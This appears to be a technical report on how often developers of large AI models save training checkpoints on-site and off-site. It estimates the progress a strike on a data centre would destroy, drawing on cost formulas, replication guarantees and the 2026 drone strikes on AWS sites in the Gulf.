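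If a strike destroyed the whole site, only an off-site copy would help, and developers decide how often to make one separately from how often they save on-site. For example, two developers might each train on 100,000 chips and save to shared storage every 40 minutes, with one sending every checkpoint to a distant site and the other sending one a week. Both would report the same checkpoint interval and recover equally well from a broken server. But if a strike destroyed both training sites just before the next off-site copy was due to leave, the first developer would lose a little over 40 minutes, or about 70,000 GPU-hours, plus the time the last transfer had taken. The second would lose a week, or 16.8 million GPU-hours.

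Developers commonly make their off-site copies from the checkpoints on shared storage, so the interval between those checkpoints limits how recent the copies can be. Developers can avoid this limit by running replicas at distant sites, or by writing checkpoints straight to a cloud storage service, as in PyTorch's test. If that service keeps its data far from the cluster, each save is already an off-site copy.

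## What keeps developers from saving more often?

A save interrupts the run while software copies the training state off the chips, so a developer who saves too often wastes computing time. Saving too rarely also wastes it, because each failure then erases more work. Better software has made the interruptions much shorter, and storing old checkpoints costs little compared with running the chips. Many developers could save more often, but they have little reason to if they are only protecting against ordinary failures.

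### Finding the best interval

Suppose a run saves after every t seconds of training, each save stalls training for c seconds, and failures occur at an average rate of f per second. The stalls then cost c/t of the training time. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it erases half an interval of work, and repeating that work costs f·t/2. The share of time lost is the sum of the two:

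L = c/t + f·t/2

A longer interval means fewer stalls but more repeated work. The loss is smallest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−c/t² + f/2 = 0, which gives t = √(2c/f)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula, after papers from 1974 and 2006. At the best interval, stalls and repeated work take equal time, and the total fraction of time lost is √(2cf).

Epoch AI applied the formula to Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. Meta's GPUs failed about once per 50,000 GPU-hours, so the run had a failure roughly every three hours, or 11,000 seconds. Epoch AI assumed that training stops while the system writes a checkpoint, which takes 2.43 seconds at 12 bytes per parameter and a storage speed of 2 TB per second. The best interval between checkpoints is then √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000) = 231 seconds, or just under four minutes, and the run loses 2.1 per cent of its time.

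If each save stalled training for 60 seconds instead, the best interval would be 19 minutes and the loss would be about 10.5 per cent. A developer who still saved every four minutes would lose a minute to stalling for every four minutes of training. The best interval and the loss both grow with the square root of the stall, so a stall 25 times as long makes them only five times as large. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) shows the same U-shaped curve for a different kind of model, with stalls of 15, 30 and 45 seconds and three failures per job.

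The share of training time lost changes little near the best interval. Doubling or halving that interval raises the loss by only a quarter, for example from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. In the last phase of the Solar Open run, when the developers saved every 81.5 minutes, Lablup put the loss at 1.82 per cent, against 1.72 per cent at the best interval. This helps explain why published intervals vary so much, since a developer can be far from the best interval and hardly notice.

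The formula leaves out restart time. A restart takes the same time however often the run saves, so restarts add to the loss without changing the best interval much. For Llama 3, Epoch AI roughly estimates that reloading a checkpoint would take five minutes. With a failure every three hours, reloading would take up about 2.8 per cent of training time, more than the stalls and repeated work combined.

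*SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, recommends a different formula when restarts are the main cost. It comes from earlier work by Saxena and colleagues, and maximises the share of time in which the system is running:

t = c + √(c² + 2c(F + R))

Here F is the average time between failures and R is the time a restart takes. For the Llama 3 example, this raises the best interval only from 231 to 237 seconds. On a 100,000-GPU cluster with a failure every 18 minutes, ten-minute restarts and the same stall, the best interval rises from 72 to 93 seconds. That cluster would spend ten minutes of every 28 restarting, so the developer would gain far more from faster restarts than from a better interval.

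The Young–Daly formula also assumes that failures are much further apart than saves. If they aren't, a run may fail several times before it reaches its next save. Under Epoch AI's more general formula, completing and saving t seconds of progress takes an average of (e^(f·t) − 1)/f + c seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes and a save every 30, the run would need about 77 minutes for each half hour of progress, even if restarts took no time. Besides half-hourly saves to shared storage, a cluster that large needs fresher copies in its servers or replicas that keep training when one of them fails.

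### Why developers don't simply buy faster storage

Epoch AI's example uses storage that writes 2 TB per second, but a developer needs much less if training continues during the write. Lockwood gives a rule for how much:

write bandwidth = checkpoint size / (interval × share of time spent writing)

He applies it to a 405-billion-parameter model trained on about 16,000 GPUs, with an interruption every 150 minutes. He sets the interval between checkpoints at a tenth of that, 15 minutes, and calls the choice "relatively arbitrary". At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint is 5.67 TB, and he allows 90 seconds, 10 per cent of the interval, to write it. The storage therefore has to write 63 GB per second, about a thirtieth of the speed in Epoch AI's example.

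For a trillion-parameter model with a 14 TB checkpoint, the same 10 per cent limit requires 58 GB per second to save every 40 minutes and 467 GB per second to save every five minutes. Saving after every 20-second training step would take 7 TB per second. A developer could use a tenth of these speeds by letting each write take the whole interval, but the newest complete copy would then be up to two intervals old, and a failure would be more likely to interrupt a write.

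Faster storage also reduces the number of GPUs a data centre can run. Lockwood explains that the bandwidth of a well-designed storage system depends on how many solid-state drives can write at once. Adding bandwidth therefore means adding drives, along with servers and network equipment to connect them. This equipment uses some of the data centre's limited power, space and cooling, which leaves less for GPUs.

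In the Llama 3 example, raising storage bandwidth from 2 to 8 TB per second would cut each stall to a quarter of its length and halve the lost time, from 2.1 to 1.05 per cent. On 16,384 GPUs, that is like adding about 170 GPUs, so the upgrade is worthwhile only if it costs less than those GPUs would. Another fourfold increase, to 32 TB per second, would be like adding only about 85 more. If the software writes checkpoints in the background, faster storage is worth even less, because the GPUs aren't waiting for it.

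The path between the training servers and the storage system may slow a save more than the storage system itself does. Lablup measured 406 bursts of checkpoint writing on the Solar Open cluster and found that they averaged about 40 GB per second, or 16 per cent of the storage system's maximum write speed of 250 GB per second. Requests queued up on the path to the storage during these bursts, so faster drives would probably have helped little.

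### How newer methods shorten the stall

Asynchronous checkpointing, which DeepSeek's system uses, removes most of the stall. Training pauses only while the software copies the state to the servers' ordinary memory. *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on PyTorch's training software, describes how a separate thread then writes that copy to storage during the next training steps.

In *GoCkpt*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of saving a model with about one billion parameters. They simulated a crash every ten minutes and used the Young–Daly formula to find each method's best interval between saves. The table shows the longest stall, the best interval and the resulting training speed after accounting for time lost to crashes.

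| Method | Stall per save | Best interval | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous (DeepSpeed) | 36.8 s | 472 steps | 412 |
| Asynchronous (PyTorch) | 12.2 s | 272 steps | 698 |
| Asynchronous, with faster transfers | 1.3 s | 89 steps | 758 |
| Same, with the copying overlapped with one training step | 1.0 s | 77 steps | 776 |
| GoCkpt | 0.4 s | 51 steps | 786 |
| GoCkpt-O, a refined version | 0.2 s | 32 steps | 794 |

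Most of the improvement comes from writing checkpoints in the background and speeding up the transfers. GoCkpt-O is less than 5 per cent faster than those two changes alone. Stalls in the test were also longer than they would be in a large run, because a single GPU had to copy the whole state. In a large cluster, each GPU copies only its own fragment, which is why PyTorch's test with a 405-billion-parameter model paused training for only about two seconds.

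*Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, points out that asynchronous saving still has limits. Copying the state out of the GPUs can slow the training running alongside it. The background write also has to finish before the next save begins, or unfinished checkpoints would pile up in memory. Four other methods try to get around these limits.

Developers can save more often by copying the training state to other servers' memory, because the training network is usually faster than the connection to storage. Epoch AI calculates that each GPU could send its 4 GB share of the Llama 3 checkpoint to four others in 0.32 seconds. By the Young–Daly formula, the best interval between saves would then fall from four minutes to about 84 seconds, and the lost time from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent. If machines fail independently, the chance of losing every copy is tiny, and in Epoch AI's model, keeping three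 copies instead of two makes it about four million times smaller. Wan and colleagues' system at ByteDance, which saves at every step, also keeps copies in other servers' memory.

Han and colleagues' TierCheck system saves small updates often and full checkpoints rarely. After every step, it records a compressed version of the gradients. For large blocks of weights, it keeps only about the largest 1 per cent of gradient entries. It holds these records in the memory of the server and a neighbouring server, and sends them to storage in the background. In most of the tests, it made a full checkpoint every 50 steps. After a failure, it loads the newest available full checkpoint and reapplies the recorded gradients. For a 20-billion-parameter model, reapplying 100 steps took 16.6 seconds, while repeating the training for those steps took 239 seconds.

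Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on 16 GPUs. Recovery took about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 after the loss of a server and 25 after the loss of a rack. But with 40-billion-parameter models, saving at every step slowed training by 10.7 to 15.1 per cent, far more than the 2.1 per cent total loss in the Llama 3 example. A larger cluster should do better, because each GPU would have less data to save. The restored state is only approximate, because TierCheck discards most of the gradient entries. Training still converged when Han and colleagues checked this, but the model they used had only 124 million parameters.

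GoCkpt spreads one save over several training steps, copying a different part of the state during each. If it copies parts A, B and C in three successive steps, the copy of A ends up two updates behind C, and the copy of B one behind. GoCkpt therefore also sends the gradients for the parts it has already copied, and the server's ordinary processor (CPU) uses them to carry out the missing updates. The gradients are about a sixth of the size of the state they update, so they add little to the data sent at first, but the total grows with every further step. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the method saves the most time when it spreads a save over seven or eight steps. On four H100 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter model, training with the two versions of GoCkpt was 1.5 to 3.1 per cent slower than with no checkpoints.

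**Rebuilding the state from network traffic.** Checkmate keeps a current copy of the training state without copying it out of the GPUs. In data-parallel training, the GPUs already send each other their gradients at every step, and the previous state and the new gradients are enough to compute the next state. Checkmate's network switches send a duplicate of the gradients to a small group of CPU servers, which apply the same updates as the GPUs.

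Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this method with 12 training machines, up to four CPU servers and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The method saved at every step without measurably slowing training. To check that the copies were correct, they interrupted the training of a small image-recognition model after every second step and restored the model from the CPU servers. Its loss followed the same curve as in an uninterrupted run.

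Checkmate's figures for Llama 3 405B come from simulation. Saving at every step with older methods would slow training by 28 per cent, because each save would add about 1.2 seconds to a 4.6-second step. That estimate counts only 6 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes, each save would add 2.8 seconds and slow training by about 60 per cent. At 6 bytes, the best interval for older methods is 32 steps, which wastes about 300,000 of the run's 21 million GPU-hours. Checkmate would waste about 4,400 GPU-hours, but would also use 166,000 hours on much cheaper CPU servers.

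Checkmate is harder to adopt than the other methods. It needs programmable switches, which cloud customers usually can't control. It also doesn't yet work with fully sharded training, a common approach that splits the weights and optimizer state across the GPUs. Bhardwaj and colleagues outline how it could. Of the four methods, only storing copies in other servers' memory has published results from training runs on thousands of chips.

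### What it costs to keep old checkpoints

Each checkpoint takes time to write and also needs storage space. A run that saves every 40 minutes for 90 days makes 3,240 checkpoints. At 14 TB each, they take up 45,360 TB, or about 45 petabytes (PB).

At $20 per terabyte a month, a typical list price for standard cloud storage in recent years, keeping every checkpoint would cost about $900,000 a month by the end of the run. Because the checkpoints accumulate gradually, the total over the 90 days would be about $1.4 million. Running 100,000 GPUs for that long would take 216 million GPU-hours. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2025 Google Cloud price of $11.06 an hour for an H100 GPU, which would bring the cost of the chips to $2.4 billion. Large developers probably pay much less, but even at $2 an hour the chips would cost $430 million, about 300 times as much as the storage. Even if storage cost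 five times as much, it would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of the chips.

Space on the cluster's fast shared storage is scarcer. Solar Open's system had a capacity of 2.25 PB, enough for 160 checkpoints of 14 TB each. Saving one every 40 minutes would fill the system in four and a half days, even if it held nothing else. The developer would then have to delete old checkpoints or move them to cheaper storage.

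A developer can delete most old checkpoints without losing much protection. Keeping every checkpoint from the last 24 hours and one a day from before that would take about 1.75 PB at the end of a 90-day run, less than 4 per cent of the full set. If the developer has to go back to before an old fault or an unstable stretch of training, the daily spacing adds at most a day of repeated work. Older versions kept only for testing the model need just the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 TB each.

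Deleting copies too early can leave a run with nothing to restore. One server may finish saving its part of a new checkpoint while another is still uploading. If the first server then deletes its part of the previous checkpoint and a failure follows, neither version may be complete. TierCheck therefore deletes copies from the servers' memory only after every part of a newer full checkpoint has reached storage. With a 20-billion-parameter model, TierCheck's files in storage usually took up no more than 342 gibibytes (GiB; one is about 1.07 GB) and briefly reached 570. A conventional system that deleted nothing had used 1,140 GiB after 100 steps.

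### What limits saving today

Large developers can now save more often than every half hour, as ByteDance and DeepSeek already do. Write bandwidth is still the main physical limit on how often they can save copies to shared storage, but a stronger reason not to save there more often is that it would bring little benefit.

In the Llama 3 example, the developer would gain little by saving more often. The four-minute interval was calculated as if every failure sent the run back to shared storage. If the servers keep their own copies, only the loss of a whole server does that, which is estimated to happen once every two and a half days. With the same 2.43-second stall, the Young–Daly formula then gives a best interval of about 17 minutes for shared storage. Saving every 17 minutes instead of every 40 would gain the developer less than 0.2 per cent of the training time. If each save took up 13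 seconds of training time, 40 minutes would be the best interval.

Finding the cause of a failure can take longer than repeating the lost work, and more frequent checkpoints don't shorten the search. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance usually needs 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine, even when the failure produces a clear error message. One job that hung without a clear error took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding GPUs that silently computed wrong results took more than eight hours of testing.

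Sun and colleagues see checkpointing as a bigger burden. They argue that saving at fixed intervals still uses considerable bandwidth, storage and, above all, training time, and that the problem gets worse as clusters grow and failures become more frequent. This fairly describes a system that stalls training for every save and sends everything to slow storage, as smaller developers' systems may well do. It applies less to a large cluster that saves in the background and keeps its newest copies in its own servers.

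All these calculations use the rate of ordinary faults, mostly in hardware, and assume that the last save survives. Counting the loss of the site as one more interruption of Llama 3's training would shorten the best interval by only about 0.1 per cent. Yet that one event could destroy every copy on the site, however recent. A developer can therefore use the formula to decide how often to save on-site, but the interval for off-site copies has to reflect the risk of losing the whole site.

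## How much progress would be lost if copies were sent to a distant site?

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model, saves a 14 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes, and sends each one to a distant site over a 100 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) line. If a strike destroyed the training site, the developer would lose about 42 minutes of training on average and about an hour at worst. Large technology companies have much faster lines, so their losses would depend mainly on how often they sent a copy.

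### From snapshot to usable copy

An off-site copy starts as an ordinary asynchronous save. The software takes a snapshot of the training state and writes it to shared storage in the background, which took a median of 3.6 minutes in the 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood analysed. Transfer software then copies the files from there to the distant site.

At the distant site, a program computes a checksum for each file and compares it with the one from the training site. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does. Once every file has arrived and its checksum matches, the program marks the checkpoint as complete. After a strike, the developer restores the newest checkpoint marked complete.

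The marker has to come last because an incomplete checkpoint can't restore a run. If a checkpoint consists of 1,000 equal fragments and 999 arrive, the missing one holds a billion of the trillion parameters. Each layer uses the output of the one before it, so a gap in one layer usually ruins the results of all the later ones. The developer could fill the gap with the same fragment from an older copy. Results from LayerCheck, which combines layers saved at different steps, suggest this might work, but Sun and colleagues tested it only while fine-tuning small models. Going back to the previous complete copy is safer, so the distant site needs room for at least two checkpoints, the last complete one and the one still arriving.

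A developer can make an interrupted transfer more useful by sending the 16-bit working weights first. They are a seventh of the checkpoint, so at 100 Gb/s they arrive within the first three minutes. If a strike then interrupts the rest of the transfer, the developer can restart from the newer weights without their optimizer state or from an older, complete checkpoint. Restarting from weights alone might set training back several hours, so the older checkpoint is probably better if it is only 40 minutes older, but the weights are better if it is a week older.

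### How fast a copy can travel

The transfer time is the size of the checkpoint divided by the speed of the line. Engineers measure line speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a 14 TB checkpoint is 112 terabits. The table gives transfer times for a line that carries nothing else.

| Line speed | 2 TB (weights only, 1 trillion parameters) | 14 TB (full checkpoint, 1 trillion) | 140 TB (full checkpoint, 10 trillion) |
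|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 31 hours | 13 days |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Gb/s | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 Tb/s | 16 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 22 seconds |

The table's 10 Gb/s row matches the business internet connection that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses as an example. Companies with their own optical networks have far more capacity. A fibre carries many wavelengths of light at once, and each is a separate channel. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*, a report on the optical equipment market, says that 100 Gb/s channels are declining in long-distance networks and that 400 and 800 Gb/s channels now sell in the highest volumes. The bottom row comes from Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), which describes a design with 64 channels of 800 Gb/s on each pair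 of fibres.

The fastest links tend to be short, however. Huang's *AI infrastructure moves toward scale-across* puts the distance between linked GPU clusters at 2 to 20 km. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits) between pairs of regions, but the buildings of the Prometheus cluster all lie within one larger region. Meta's first links of the 64-channel design also need no amplifier sites, which are used on links longer than 150 km. Such links could move a checkpoint almost instantly, but perhaps not far enough to protect it from a strike on the original site.

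Fast long-distance links exist too. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network joining its AI data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km apart, though Microsoft gives no speed for the link. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a total capacity of 200 Tb/s, according to Epoch AI, and 1 per cent of that would carry a 14 TB checkpoint in under a minute. Distance adds almost no delay, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre.

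A line keeps up with a training run only if each checkpoint finishes transferring before the next is ready. Sending 14 TB every 40 minutes takes at least 47 Gb/s, which is less than a thousandth of the capacity of one of Meta's fibre pairs. A 140 TB checkpoint at the same interval would need 467 Gb/s. Even sending 14 TB after every 20-second training step would take only 5.6 Tb/s, about a ninth of a fibre pair's capacity, so the cluster's shared storage would probably limit how often checkpoints could be sent before the line did.

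A developer who saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes can't send them all over a 10 Gb/s line, because each transfer takes more than three hours. If the software queued them all, the delay would grow with every save, and after one day the newest complete copy at the distant site would be more than 19 hours old. The software should instead skip to the newest checkpoint whenever the line is free. It would then send every fifth checkpoint, or one every 200 minutes.

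### What cloud providers promise

A developer without its own network can pay a cloud provider to make the off-site copy, but the provider may confirm a save before the distant copy exists. Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability* explains that its storage service confirms a write once the data is in at least two zones of one region. If the customer has chosen storage in two or more regions, the service then copies the data to another region. Google Cloud warns that data not yet copied could be lost if the first region is physically destroyed.

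By default, Google Cloud aims to copy 99.9 per cent of new files to the second region within an hour and all of them within 12 hours. With its faster option, turbo replication, it aims to copy all new files within 15 minutes, whatever their size. Copying a 14 TB checkpoint in that time requires an average speed of about 124 Gb/s.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar service. According to AWS's *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects*, most copying between regions takes under 15 minutes, but it sometimes takes up to 48 hours, and large files can take several hours. AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control* describes a paid option that copies 99.9 per cent of files within 15 minutes and notifies the customer when a file is late.

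A checkpoint is usable only once all its files have arrived, so a promise to deliver 99.9 per cent of files on time could still leave most checkpoints late. If a checkpoint has 1,000 files and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being late, the chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 5,000 files, it is below 1 per cent. Real delays probably cluster, since one network fault can hold up many files at once, and that would make it more likely that every file in a checkpoint arrives on time. Still, a developer who needs the whole checkpoint within 15 minutes should prefer a promise that covers every file.

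The AWS guarantee also doesn't apply when a customer copies data at more than 1 Gb/s, unless AWS has agreed to a higher limit. A developer sending 14 TB every 40 minutes would need nearly 50 times that rate. If AWS misses its target, the *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement* entitles the customer only to a credit against future fees for the replication service. Even a full credit would be worth far less than the GPU time lost if a strike came before the checkpoint had finished copying.

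### The age of the newest copy when a strike comes

Let T be the off-site interval, the time between one checkpoint sent to the distant site and the next, and L the replication lag. The newest off-site copy is L old when it is completed and T + L old just before the next one replaces it. A strike at a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in between, so:

average lost progress = T/2 + L

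worst lost progress = T + L

In the trillion-parameter example, T is 40 minutes. The lag is about 22 minutes, made up of 3.6 minutes to write to shared storage and 18.7 minutes for the transfer. (Lockwood's 3.6 minutes were for a checkpoint of about 11 TB, but writing 14 TB in that time requires 65 GB per second, well within the range he found.) The average loss is half of T plus the lag, or 42 minutes, and the worst is all of T plus the lag, or 62 minutes. On 100,000 GPUs, that is 70,000 GPU-hours on average (0.03 per cent of a 90-day run) and 103,000 at worst (0.05 per cent).

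The next table converts these losses into dollars at $3 an hour for each H100, a GPU released in 2022, so an hour on the whole cluster costs $300,000. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article, quotes Silicon Data figures that put H100 rent at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius was raising its H100 price to $4.50 an hour starting in October. A company that owns its chips or rents them on long contracts may pay less, while newer chips cost about twice as much to rent.

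| Off-site copies | Average loss | GPU-hours | Value at $3 per GPU-hour | Share of a 90-day run | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 40 minutes, at 100 Gb/s | 42 minutes | 70,000 | $210,000 | 0.03% | 62 minutes |
| Every 200 minutes, at 10 Gb/s | 4.8 hours | 480,000 | $1.5 million | 0.2% | 6.5 hours |
| Daily, at 100 Gb/s | 12.4 hours | 1.2 million | $3.7 million | 0.6% | 24.4 hours |
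| Weekly, at 100 Gb/s | 84 hours | 8.4 million | $25 million | 3.9% | 168 hours |
| None | 45 days | 108 million | $324 million | 50% | 90 days |

Even weekly off-site copies, about 13 during the run, prevent 92 per cent of the average loss. Switching to daily copies saves another 72 hours of training on average, and copying every 40 minutes saves less than 12 hours more.

A strike also destroys less progress if the developer sends copies continuously over a slow line than if they send one copy a day over a fast line. On average, the developer with the 10 Gb/s line loses less than half as much as the one who sends a daily copy at 100 Gb/s.

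A 1 Tb/s line would cut the lag in the example from 22 minutes to between five and six, and the average loss from 42 minutes to about 25. An even faster line could reduce the loss by at most two more minutes, because the rest is the time spent writing to shared storage plus half the interval between checkpoints. To lose less than that, the developer would have to save checkpoints more often. With DeepSeek's five-minute interval and the same lag, the average loss would be about eight minutes. The lag can be longer than the interval because the software can write one checkpoint to storage while it transfers the previous one.

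A developer that used data parallelism across several distant sites would not have to send a separate copy anywhere. A strike on one site would destroy only a step or so of progress, unless the software had split the optimizer state between the sites to save memory. Epoch AI cites an NVIDIA test that trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. It also sketches a much larger run across 23 sites, and estimates that the 4,800 km network joining them would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. But it expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, while they can find enough power for them. A developer with a single campus still needs an off-site copy.

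The table's dollar figures cover only lost progress. SemiAnalysis' *100000 H100 Clusters* puts the cost of the servers for a 100,000-GPU cluster at more than $4 billion, about 12 times the average value of the progress lost with no off-site copy.

### What interval would the risk of a strike justify?

The square-root rule that sets the best interval for ordinary failures also works for strikes, with the price of an off-site copy taking the place of the stall in training. If each copy costs k dollars, an hour of the cluster's time is worth V dollars, and strikes occur at an average rate of r per hour, the expected cost per hour is:

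k/T + r·V·(T/2 + L)

The lag adds to the cost but doesn't affect the best interval, which is:

T = √(2k / (r·V))

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists replication within North America or within Europe at $0.02 per gibibyte by default and $0.04 for turbo replication. A 14 TB checkpoint is about 13,000 gibibytes, so one copy costs about $260 by default or $520 with turbo replication. Storing the second copy adds about $290 a month, but a developer who deletes old copies quickly pays little of that. Sending a copy to another continent costs more, for example about $650 from North America to Europe. With V at $300,000, the only remaining unknown is the strike rate. Nobody can measure it, so the rates in the table are assumptions.

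| Assumed strike rate | Best interval at $520 a copy | Best interval at $260 a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance a year | 55 hours | 39 hours |
| 10% chance a year | 17 hours | 12 hours |
| One expected a year | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| One expected a month | 1.6 hours | 1.1 hours |

The square root reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. A price for GPU time that is wrong by a factor of two changes the interval by only about 40 per cent. But the strike rate is uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, so the interval is still uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

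At a 1 per cent yearly risk of a strike, copying every 40 minutes would cost much more than the GPU time it would be expected to save. Over 90 days, 3,240 copies at $520 each would cost $1.7 million, but would reduce the expected loss from strikes by only about $20,000 compared with copying every 55 hours. A developer could still easily afford this as insurance, since $1.7 million is about 0.3 per cent of the $648 million that the GPUs cost over the same period. A company with spare capacity on its own network would also pay much less per copy than a cloud customer. If each copy cost it $52, the best interval at a 1 per cent yearly risk would fall from 55 hours to 17.

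This sum's main omission is the value of time. A developer racing to release a model before a rival may lose far more from a day's delay than the $7.2 million that the GPUs cost that day. By the same formula, a 1 per cent yearly risk of a strike justifies daily copies at $520 each if an hour's delay costs the developer about $1.6 million, roughly five times the cost of the GPU time. That seems plausible for a leading developer. A copy every 40 minutes would be justified only if an hour's delay cost about $2 billion, which seems far too much, although at one expected strike a year the figure drops to about $20 million.

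However, a developer that loses its cluster may wait months for a new one, and repeating a few more hours of training would then add little to the delay. Lost hours matter most to a developer that can move the run to another cluster straight away.

The formula also assumes the strike comes at a random moment. An attacker who knew the copying schedule could strike just before a new copy was completed and destroy T + L of progress. Against such an attacker, the best interval is shorter by a factor of √2, or 39 hours instead of 55. The developer could instead send copies at irregular times, so the attacker wouldn't know when to strike.

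The risk of a strike probably rises in an international crisis, and a developer can respond within minutes by sending copies more often. Fires, floods and earthquakes can also destroy a site, so the relevant rate is the rate of losing the site for any reason, which must be higher than the rate of strikes alone.

### What minutes of warning would allow

If a warning comes early enough, the developer can choose when to take a last checkpoint, send it off-site before the strike, and lose only the training done after that checkpoint. The interval between routine copies no longer matters, but the lag still does. In the 100 Gb/s example, an hour's warning reduces the loss to about 22 minutes of training. A developer who copies every 55 hours gains much more, because its average loss falls from about 28 hours to the same 22 minutes.

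If the warning is shorter than the lag, a new full checkpoint can't arrive in time. Copies already in transit may still arrive, but they would have done so without the warning. The developer can speed up the transfer by clearing other traffic from the line or by sending only the 16-bit weights. At 100 Gb/s, the weights take 2.7 minutes to transfer, or a little over three minutes including the write to shared storage.

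With a faster line, the developer could save everything almost as quickly. At 1 Tb/s, a full checkpoint takes five to six minutes if the transfer starts after the write finishes, and less than four if the software sends each file as soon as it is written. To go much faster, the training servers would have to send their fragments straight to the distant site, without waiting for shared storage.

How much warning a developer would get depends on the weapon and on who detects it. A drone flying at 180 km per hour takes almost three hours to cover 500 km, long enough to send a 14 TB checkpoint over a 100 Gb/s line, or just the 16-bit weights over a 10 Gb/s line. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in minutes. By the time someone has detected it, worked out its target and told the data centre, there may be no time left to send anything. A saboteur inside the site might give no warning.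 To use a short warning, the developer would need software that starts the copy automatically when an alert arrives, because a discussion among staff could easily take longer than the transfer.

Sending an extra copy after a false alarm would cost about $520 at Google Cloud's turbo price and interrupt training for a couple of seconds. If the last off-site copy is 12 hours old, a strike would destroy progress that took $3.6 million worth of GPU time. An extra copy is worth sending if the alert means even a 1-in-7,000 chance of a strike after the copy has arrived. A developer could reasonably send one after every air-raid alert in the region, or every few hours during a crisis.

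## When would an off-site copy fail to save the run?

An off-site copy saves the run only if it survives the attack and the developer can restore it. The formula for lost progress, half the off-site interval plus the replication lag, assumes both. The same attack may destroy the copy, intruders may delete it, or the training state may already have been corrupt when the software copied it. Even with an intact copy, the developer may lack the keys, code or data needed to use it. In 2026, drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and Yandex's in Russia showed the risk to customers who keep their only copies within reach of an attack, although there is no public sign that any of these sites was training a frontier model.

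### Copies in the same region

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and divide most regions into availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes zones as separate data centres that back each other up if a fire or power cut disables one. A copy of a checkpoint in a second zone is therefore safe from a fire in the first, but a wartime attack could destroy both copies because the same drones can reach every zone in a region.

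AWS has three zones in its UAE region. According to its status messages (AWS, 2026), objects struck a data centre in one zone on the afternoon of 1 March, local time, and started a fire. The fire department then cut the power, including the generators. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally because Amazon designed it to withstand the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power, and customers' attempts to store and read data began failing at high rates. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from the firefighting damaged some of the equipment.

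Nearly 60 AWS services went down, including storage, databases, virtual machines and the console through which customers manage them, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. This made it hard to fall back on the undamaged zones. The software company Kong tried to move its services to other zones in Bahrain, but Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services there weren't responding. Customers who already kept a replica in another region could switch to it, as Snowflake advised users of its database service in *AWS* (2026).

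By 3 March, S3 in the UAE could store and retrieve new files, but it still often failed to retrieve files stored before the strikes. AWS warned that full recovery depended on repairing the buildings. A developer whose only spare checkpoint was stored there would have had to wait without knowing whether the checkpoint would ever be readable.

Some customers waited for AWS to restore their data, but in September it announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain, where a second zone had failed in April. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces the announcements and includes AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand.

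| Location of the only copy | UAE, as of September 2026 | Bahrain, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first zone to be damaged | lost | lost |
| Storage spread across the region's zones | recovery still under way | lost |
| A region outside the conflict | available | available |

*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) described the losses as deletion, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Help Net Security, 2026) called them permanent. AWS said more narrowly that it was "unable to restore access", which leaves open whether some drives still hold readable data. But AWS also said it had exhausted every option for Bahrain, so customers there should probably regard their data as gone.

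AWS also reported that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data that was still accessible. Copying was possible only because the damage was partial and, in Bahrain, because about a month passed between the first zone's failure and the second's. A strike that destroyed a whole site at once would leave no time to copy data out. AWS hasn't published how many customers lost data or how old the surviving backups were, so the episode can't be used to check estimates of replication lag.

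The AWS outages also provide little evidence about training runs. According to the Reuters report *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, published in The Times of Israel, the outages disrupted some banking operations, which is consistent with the sites mostly hosting ordinary cloud services. The outages also disrupted SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training models, so some customers may have been training smaller models there.

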